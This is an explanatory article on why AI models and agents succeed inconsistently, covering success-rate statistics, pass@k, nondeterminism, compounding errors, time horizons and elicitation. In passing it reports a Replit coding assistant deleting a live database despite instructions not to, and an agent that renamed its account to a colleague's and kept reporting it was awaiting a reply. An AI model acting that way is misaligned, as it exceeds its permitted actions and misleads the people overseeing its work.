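# Partially reliable capabilities in large AI models and how builders plan for them

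## What does it mean for a model to have an ability that is not yet dependable?

A partially reliable capability is an ability that a model shows on some attempts, or on some tasks of a given kind, but not consistently enough for people to depend on it. For example, a model might write a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next, or add three-digit numbers correctly about four times out of five. New abilities in large AI models often start out this way. An early sign of one is the first repeatable successes at a kind of task that the model still mostly fails. Companies that train models, and the companies and people who use them, have to decide what to do about such abilities, and the right decision depends a good deal on the kind of unreliability.

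### How a model produces an answer

Most of these models are large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these random draws, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on another.

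The prompt is the text the model starts from. It contains the user's question and often instructions, documents or worked examples. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Longer reasoning takes more computing time.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to what they return. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the instructions and tools, runs the steps and manages what the model can see at each one. In their study of how much harnesses matter, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also count taking a majority vote over several answers, or having one model call another, as part of the harness. A test of an agent is therefore always a test of the harness and the model together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude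 models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Scoring needs a verifier, which is a test, program, model or person that judges whether an attempt succeeded. Judging can be harder than it looks. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by saying the flight is booked, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

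### An ability as a success rate

A model can have an ability without succeeding every time, but a single success isn't enough to show that it has one. If one success were enough, almost any system would qualify. A program that prints random digits will eventually print the right answer to any sum, and nobody would say that it can add. Requiring success every time is too strict, because even accountants sometimes make mistakes when they add.

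A more workable definition of an ability is the probability that a given model completes a kind of task with a stated prompt, set of tools and amount of computing time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, write this for a single task q as P(q) = E[V(y, q)]. Here y is an answer sampled from the model, V is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over all the answers the model might produce. P(q) is therefore the share of attempts that would pass if the model made infinitely many. Averaging P(q) over the tasks in a benchmark gives the success rate, which papers often call pass@1.

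A success rate alone doesn't settle whether a model can do a task. Wang and colleagues treat a task as out of the model's reach if its success rate is below about 2.3%, because if 128 attempts all fail, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3 in 128. They call a task feasible if the rate is at least 12.5%, which means eight attempts produce at least one correct answer on average. They call tasks between these thresholds "transitional".

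Calling a task "feasible" at a 12.5% success rate is generous, since eight attempts will all fail about a third of the time. A programmer who can easily run many attempts and test them automatically might be content with that rate, while someone who gets a single answer and can't check it would call the same model useless at the task. So whether an ability is dependable depends on what the user wants from the model as well as on the model itself.

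### Can a language model do arithmetic?

How reliably a model does arithmetic can depend heavily on the length of the numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was unusually large for its time. The researchers tested it on 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt. It got 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit additions right, but only 25 to 26% of four-digit additions and subtractions and 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. The next largest model in the same family solved two-digit problems only half the time and every other type less than 10% of the time.

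The model was probably calculating, though unreliably, rather than recalling memorised answers. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that people make when calculating and that a memorised table would not produce.

The prompt also made a large difference. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 4.0% with no worked example, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. Each figure is GPT-3's success rate under one set of conditions, and none of them is its "true" ability.

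Models have since become far better at arithmetic, but their accuracy still depends on conditions. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all from 2025), to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

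Giving a model more computing time can matter as much as giving it a tool. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models and found that those answering without reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division. Results improved only when models could reason at length, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

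Two results from the summer of 2026 suggest that whether a model can multiply large numbers depends on whether it may write out intermediate steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, but that even frontier models (the most capable of the day) can't solve five-digit ones that way. Yet in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test with an update from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes on seven multiplications, the hardest of which was nine digits by nine, though they attempted each one five times. These models probably worked through intermediate steps before answering, which would explain the difference.

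### What an average can hide

Even with the conditions fixed, a success rate doesn't show how reliable a model is on any one problem. GPT-3's 80.2% is an average over 2,000 different sums. It could mean that the model would always solve four-fifths of them and never the rest, or that it had about an 80% chance of solving each one.

Suppose two models both score 50% on a set of ten tasks. The steady model solves the same five tasks every time, while the erratic model has an even chance of solving each of the ten. The difference doesn't show in a single run, but it does over three attempts per task. The steady model still solves only its five tasks. The erratic model has an 87.5% chance of solving a given task at least once in three attempts, but only a 12.5% chance of solving it all three times. Researchers call the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k.

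The steady model and the erratic model call for different remedies. Retrying the steady model doesn't help, but users can learn which tasks it does well and leave it to do them. With the erratic model, retrying helps a lot if users can recognise a good answer, but they can't trust its first answer on any task.

Real models are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that METR would expect it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

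This limits how much retrying can help. If GPT-5 solved the "sometimes" tasks about half the time, its overall success rate was about 50%. Unlimited retries with a perfect verifier would raise that to only about two-thirds, because the tasks it never solved would stay unsolved.

The division into thirds is approximate because METR normally runs each task only six times, so "every time" most likely means six out of six. A model that solves a task 90% of the time would succeed in all six runs slightly more than half the time, and a model that solves it 10% of the time would fail all six just as often. GPT-5 therefore probably solves sometimes some of the tasks that it appeared to solve always or never. The tasks were also self-contained problems, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the proportions may differ for messier work.

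GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models can handle much longer tasks, but they are still inconsistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Each task was run five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, including those using the newest models.

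### Abilities that appear only with a better prompt or tool

A model may be able to do a task even if it fails every attempt. The prompt may be poor, or the harness may lack something the model needs, and further attempts under the same conditions, however many, will not show that either is the cause.

In CORE-Bench, a benchmark, an agent gets the code and data of a published scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. In December 2025 the Princeton team behind the benchmark reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. The 78% run also cost less, at $87 compared with more than $150 for each of the model's two 42% runs, according to the team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

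The score then rose again, to 95%, with no change to the model or harness. The team had checked the failures by hand and found eight tasks where the agent's correct answer was marked wrong, and one that could no longer be solved because a dataset had disappeared from the web. Few of these errors were visible when the best agents scored around 20%. Any success rate also depends on the grading, and faulty grading can make a dependable ability look only partly reliable.

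Claude Code is not the better harness for every model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% in it, against 51% in the team's own harness. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in the older harness may have helped weaker models and got in the way of a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that, on one benchmark, switching harnesses improved some models' performance and hurt others'. In their data, the harness accounted for more of the variation in performance at a given price than the model did, though they compared only a few harnesses.

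### Who has to plan for it

Model developers, the companies that train the models, need to know the most that a model can do. Finding out takes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or extra training to bring out the model's best performance. Developers also need to know the success rate on each task, because further training can build on occasional successes. A model that has a dangerous ability can still be a cause for concern even if it fails most of the time.

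Product builders need to know how often their own harness succeeds on their own customers' tasks. A published benchmark score is a weak guide to that, as the gap between 42% and 78% suggests. The success rate also goes out of date with each new model. Anthropic says that teams with their own tests can move to a new model within days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. Anthropic sells models and has an interest in quick upgrades, but its claim is plausible, and the CORE-Bench team likewise expects builders to have to keep reworking their harnesses.

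Downstream users, the people and companies that work with a model made by someone else, usually see one answer at a time, and an average success rate is little help in judging that answer. They need to know which kinds of task fail, whether a failure will be visible, and how much harm it would do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable as a system that acts alone. One of their examples is a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

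## Why does the same model succeed on one attempt and fail on the next?

A model's results can vary between attempts for several reasons. Software picks each token partly at random, the arithmetic inside the model is not perfectly repeatable, and a small change in the prompt or in a tool's response can lead to a different answer. The model may also interpret a vague request differently each time. These effects may not matter much on a short question, but a task with hundreds of steps gives them hundreds of chances to affect the result, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

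### Random sampling

The software that runs a language model usually has a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

Randomness between attempts can change a benchmark score by a few percentage points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require an agent to fix reported problems in real software. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so if a newer model beats an older one by two or three points on a single run, its lead may be due to chance.

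Results on individual tasks varied far more. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on more than a third of the tasks. Devstral 2, a stronger model running in the other harness, had mixed results on about 27%.

This variation largely cancels out in an average. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 coding scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet the model passed 16 of the 32 scenarios on some runs and failed them on others.

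Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably fix this inconsistency. In one harness, it cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, probably because some randomness helps that model find an approach that works. Devstral 2's score stayed at about 64%. Runs still varied at temperature 0, with DeepSWE-preview's scores ranging from 18.2% to 21.4%.

### Numerical differences

A model at temperature 0 should in theory give the same answer every time, but its answers can still vary because computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds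 0.1, it gets 0.1.

The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the fastest way to organise the additions depends on the size of the batch. So a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model. The lab found that an identical batch gives an identical result, although engineers had often blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

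Most of these rounding differences don't affect the output. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. The lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the responses diverged further after that.

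The lab fixed this by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched, but the model ran slower: a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the fix for SGLang, another program for running models.

For models that reason at length, rounding can change whether the final answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the processing chips, can change a model's reasoning and affect its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 wherever the model supported it, so random sampling can't explain the inconsistency they found in those models.

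A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unreliable. It might answer one wording of a question incorrectly every time and another wording correctly.

### Wording, formats and tools

Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by having a model rewrite each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". In separate tests, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed formats such as the names of data fields. Tool failures and format changes had little effect on most models. But rewording lowered many models' accuracy, by widely varying amounts, and the newest models were only modestly better.

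It is surprising that agents handle a broken tool better than a reworded instruction, since a broken tool makes the task harder and rewording doesn't. One likely reason is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, so the agent knows to try again, but nothing warns it when it has misread an instruction.

Tools can cause failures when they go wrong without reporting an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. It also cites a test in which the confirmation of an action was lost on its way back to the agent. Simply retrying carried out the action twice in 53% of trials.

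Some failures that look like the model's come from the software around it. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

### Vague tasks

An agent asked to "clean up the customer list" might remove duplicates on one attempt and inactive customers on the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions as one source of variation between runs, but the size of the effect is hard to determine.

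The best clue to whether ambiguous instructions cause this inconsistency comes from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, agents scored higher but did not reliably become more consistent. Ambiguity was probably not the main reason for the inconsistency there, but the test is weak because it removed tasks with wrong answer keys along with the ambiguous ones.

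Wang, Wen and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs to the first error that led to the failure. In 13 of them, about one in seven, that error arose while the system was still establishing the task's goals, limits and permissions, though not all 13 involved a vague request. Most of the runs attempted benchmark questions with definite answers. Everyday requests are often vaguer, so errors at this stage may well account for a larger share of failures in ordinary use.

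### How small error rates add up

If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete it 90% of the time.

By the same formula, an agent has probability s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and at 99.9% this rises to 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of single steps can therefore make progress look slower than it is. On such a test, a gain of 0.9 percentage points would be easy to overlook, even though it makes the task an agent can complete with the same probability ten times as long.

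The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that an error on one step doesn't affect the others, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. All three assumptions are false to some extent, and much of the research since 2025 has been about how far off they are.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, which measure a task by how long it takes a human expert. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), where T is the agent's 50% horizon.

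With this model, we can predict all the other horizons from one measured horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the measurements.

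GPT-5 fits Ord's model less well. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. Ord's model also predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on about 88% of 25-minute tasks, compared with the estimated 80%.

This gap alone is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. But other models showed a gap in the same direction. OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, and Claude Opus 4 had 80 and 20.

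The most likely explanation is that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, a possibility Ord had raised. Suppose GPT-5 has a half-life of 22 hours on half of the tasks and 35 minutes on the other half. It would then succeed on 99% of the easier 25-minute tasks and 61% of the harder ones, for an average of 80%. On tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the rates would be 93% and 7%, for an average of 50%. These half-lives are invented, but they reproduce GPT-5's 80% and 50% horizons with a constant chance of failure per minute within each task.

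METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 support the same conclusion. They gave mixed results on about a third of the tasks near the model's 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for GPT-5, six attempts at each would have given mixed results on more than nine in ten.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which a number k describes how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, and mostly about 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37, so their success rate drops off more slowly on very long tasks. With k at 0.6, GPT-5's predicted 80% horizon would be about 21 minutes, much closer to the measured 25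 minutes than the constant-rate prediction.

Ord takes this to mean that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. That may be true, but the data don't show it, because the curves are fitted only to whether each run succeeded, not to when the failed runs went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because the longest tasks that an agent completes will mostly be easy ones.

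The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues studied how models fail within a single long task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

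Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, whereas p^n assumes it stays constant. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because the prompt now included the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they did worse the more errors it contained.

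The researchers' explanation is that language models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Making the model larger did not help, but Qwen3 models allowed to reason before each answer kept their accuracy even when every past answer was wrong.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best. By the p^n formula, GPT-5 made roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

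These results come from a simple, artificial task, but agents' errors also cluster in more realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

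Part of that jump comes from task difficulty, not from one error causing another. Hard tasks produce more errors, so a step that follows an error is more likely to belong to a hard task. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study that allowed for this by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After an agent departed from the usual course, its next action was still 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. This is good evidence that errors cause further errors, though less often than the raw figures suggest.

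In real work, an error can also do damage outside the model's text. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Reasoning carefully about each new turn would not have helped unless the agent had checked whom it had written to.

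### Recovery and clustered failures

Because errors cluster, p^n can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong overall. If the errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-step runs will have no errors. If all the errors fall in one-tenth of the runs, 90% of runs will have none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats p^n as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It also says that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

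*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in business software. On one expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on one run and 0.10 on another. The paper attributes such swings to the way early choices in a long workflow determine what the agent can do later.

The formula also leaves out recovery. Wang, Wen and colleagues model an agent that has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. Once it has gone wrong, each further step carries a 5% chance of making the failure permanent. If the agent never corrects itself, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, that rises to about 60%. These numbers are illustrative, but in general an agent that makes mistakes fairly often can still be dependable if it notices and fixes them.

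So far, agents recover from their mistakes only some of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, they went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. The software agents overlooked most of their own errors, but they got more useful feedback from tests, which exposed mistakes when they failed and confirmed repairs when they passed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback on whether they had fixed it.

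*ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated world where they have to survive, reports a similar divide. Most agents eventually recovered from errors that the simulation reported, often after much trial and error. When no error was reported, they tended to forget details they had read earlier and leave out final steps.

Even when evidence of an error is available, agents often don't use it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistake before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures exclude runs that recovered and succeeded, and they rely on a language model's classifications, so they are a poor guide to how often agents miss such evidence overall. Users can miss errors too. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct on its own in 84% of failed software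 and computer-use runs.

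## How do developers find an ability that shows up only rarely?

The randomness that makes a model sometimes fail at tasks it can usually do also lets it occasionally succeed at tasks it usually fails. Developers look for these rare successes by running the same test many times. They also try better prompts, other tools, more computing time or a little extra training, any of which can lead a model that never succeeded to succeed sometimes. They then have to check that a success reflects a real ability rather than a lucky guess or a faulty test.

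### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Researchers at OpenAI noticed early on that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although nobody had trained it specifically to write code. The company trained GPT models further on public code and called the result Codex. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and wrote at least one working program for 70.2% of them when it had 100 attempts.

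The second figure is Codex's pass@100. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. On one HumanEval problem, Codex succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, which gives it about a 39% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

In practice p is unknown, and testers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but on average this gives too low an answer. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the c successes, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts would include at least one success:

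pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose that one attempt in 200 succeeded. Half of the possible selections of 100 attempts include that success, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%, whereas the simpler method gives 39%. Either estimate could be far off for a single problem, but the method that counts selections is right on average.

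The best temperature also depends on k. For one small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more randomness produces more varied programs and only one of them has to work. A developer looking for rare successes should therefore use different settings from one who wants a single good answer.

### How much a few successes prove

Suppose a model succeeds twice in 300 attempts at a task, which is close to what Anthropic saw when it tested whether a Claude model could write attacks on the Firefox browser. The best estimate of the success rate is 0.67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08% to 2.4%, or from about one success in 1,200 attempts to one in 40.

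A run of failures can't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails all n attempts, a tester can rule out only success rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so 100 failures leave open any rate up to about 3%. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, and a tester would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. At a 0.1% success rate, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts.

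Testing many tasks creates the opposite problem, because a few flukes are almost certain. If a model has a 1% success rate on each of 100 tasks and gets five attempts at each, it will probably solve about five tasks once. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, guard against this by counting a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five independent attempts solve it. The rule screens out most flukes but misses a lot of real ability. A model with a 10% success rate on a task would pass only about 8% of the time.

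A tester can keep sampling a model's answers until a set number of them, r, have passed, rather than fixing the number of attempts in advance. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the total number of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Easy tasks finish quickly, which leaves more computing time for hard ones. With a limit of around 100,000 attempts per task, the researchers measured success rates of about 1 in 100,000 in small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test.

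To save time, Hu and colleagues stop after only one or two successes (r = 1 or 2), which makes the estimates rough. With r = 1 and a task that has a 1% success rate, the first success comes within 20 attempts about 18% of the time, and the tester then estimates the rate at 5% or more. Averaging over many tasks doesn't fix this, because the average estimate for such a task is nearly five times the true rate. Waiting for at least two successes and estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts, would remove the bias.

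### What thousands of attempts uncover

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of repeated sampling, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. The models it tested are now far behind the frontier. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported faults in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

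More attempts did not always help. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

For many of the models, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts raised the share of problems solved by a similar amount. This is odd because the chance that all k attempts at a problem fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance of failure shrinks exponentially as k grows, so a model should solve any given problem fairly quickly or hardly ever.

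Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the pattern to the spread of difficulty within a benchmark. They confirmed that each problem follows the exponential formula. But a benchmark usually includes some problems with very low success rates, and once the easier ones are solved, further progress depends on these.

For example, suppose a model's success rates on a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If the model instead had a 50% success rate on every problem, its average score on one attempt would be the same, but only 0.2% of the problems would remain unsolved after nine attempts.

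More generally, the unsolved share after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b), where b is smaller when more of the problems have success rates near zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that each halving of the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. If b is 0.3, that is about ten times as many.

Running thousands of attempts at every problem takes a lot of compute, and the estimator that Chen and colleagues used can't give pass@k when k exceeds the number of attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate the spread of success rates from a small sample and use it to calculate pass@k. They also make most of their attempts on the hardest problems, because an easy problem's pass@1000 is almost the same whether its success rate is 25% or 75%. Their predictions were much closer than those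 of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

The method assumes that a model has some chance, however small, of solving each problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* allows for problems that a model will never solve, and no finite number of failures can prove that a problem is one of them. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise warns that successes nobody has observed "may be rare rather than impossible".

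Models can sometimes solve problems by other means that they fail under ordinary sampling. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) took maths problems that small models had failed on all six random attempts. They then ran each model six more times with the randomness turned off, and in five of those runs they replaced part of the model's internal state. The models solved between 10% and 23% of the problems in the new runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Six more ordinary attempts would also have solved some of them, so the altered state may not account for all of the improvement.

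A rare success is also less useful if nobody can recognise it, and a majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer maths problems repeatedly, then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best selection method picked a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

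The same gap appears in recent work with a trained verifier. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 raised pass@k on a hard problem set from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answer stayed at about 38%. High pass@k is good evidence that a model can produce a right answer, but a product built on retries also needs a way to identify that answer among the attempts.

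### Changing the conditions: elicitation

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how AISI's testers try to bring out a model's best performance. Testers establish a baseline and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They look for gross failures and fix them, and make sure the model can use its tools properly. They also try different prompts, such as asking the model to break the task into parts, and may generate several answers and choose the best. More elaborate set-ups have several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

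AISI cites research estimating that these changes can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* introduced this kind of comparison under the name "compute-equivalent gain".

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, but other parts of a harness can matter more. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an improved harness that raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on a set of coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the improved prompts lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Removing the harness's "skills", which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work, lowered the score on web tasks by 6.9 points, and removing its scripts lowered the score on office tasks by 7.4.

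Researchers disagree about how much the harness as a whole matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That gain was smaller than the one from Claude Code on CORE-Bench. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that when three other models attempted 642 tasks in three harnesses, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

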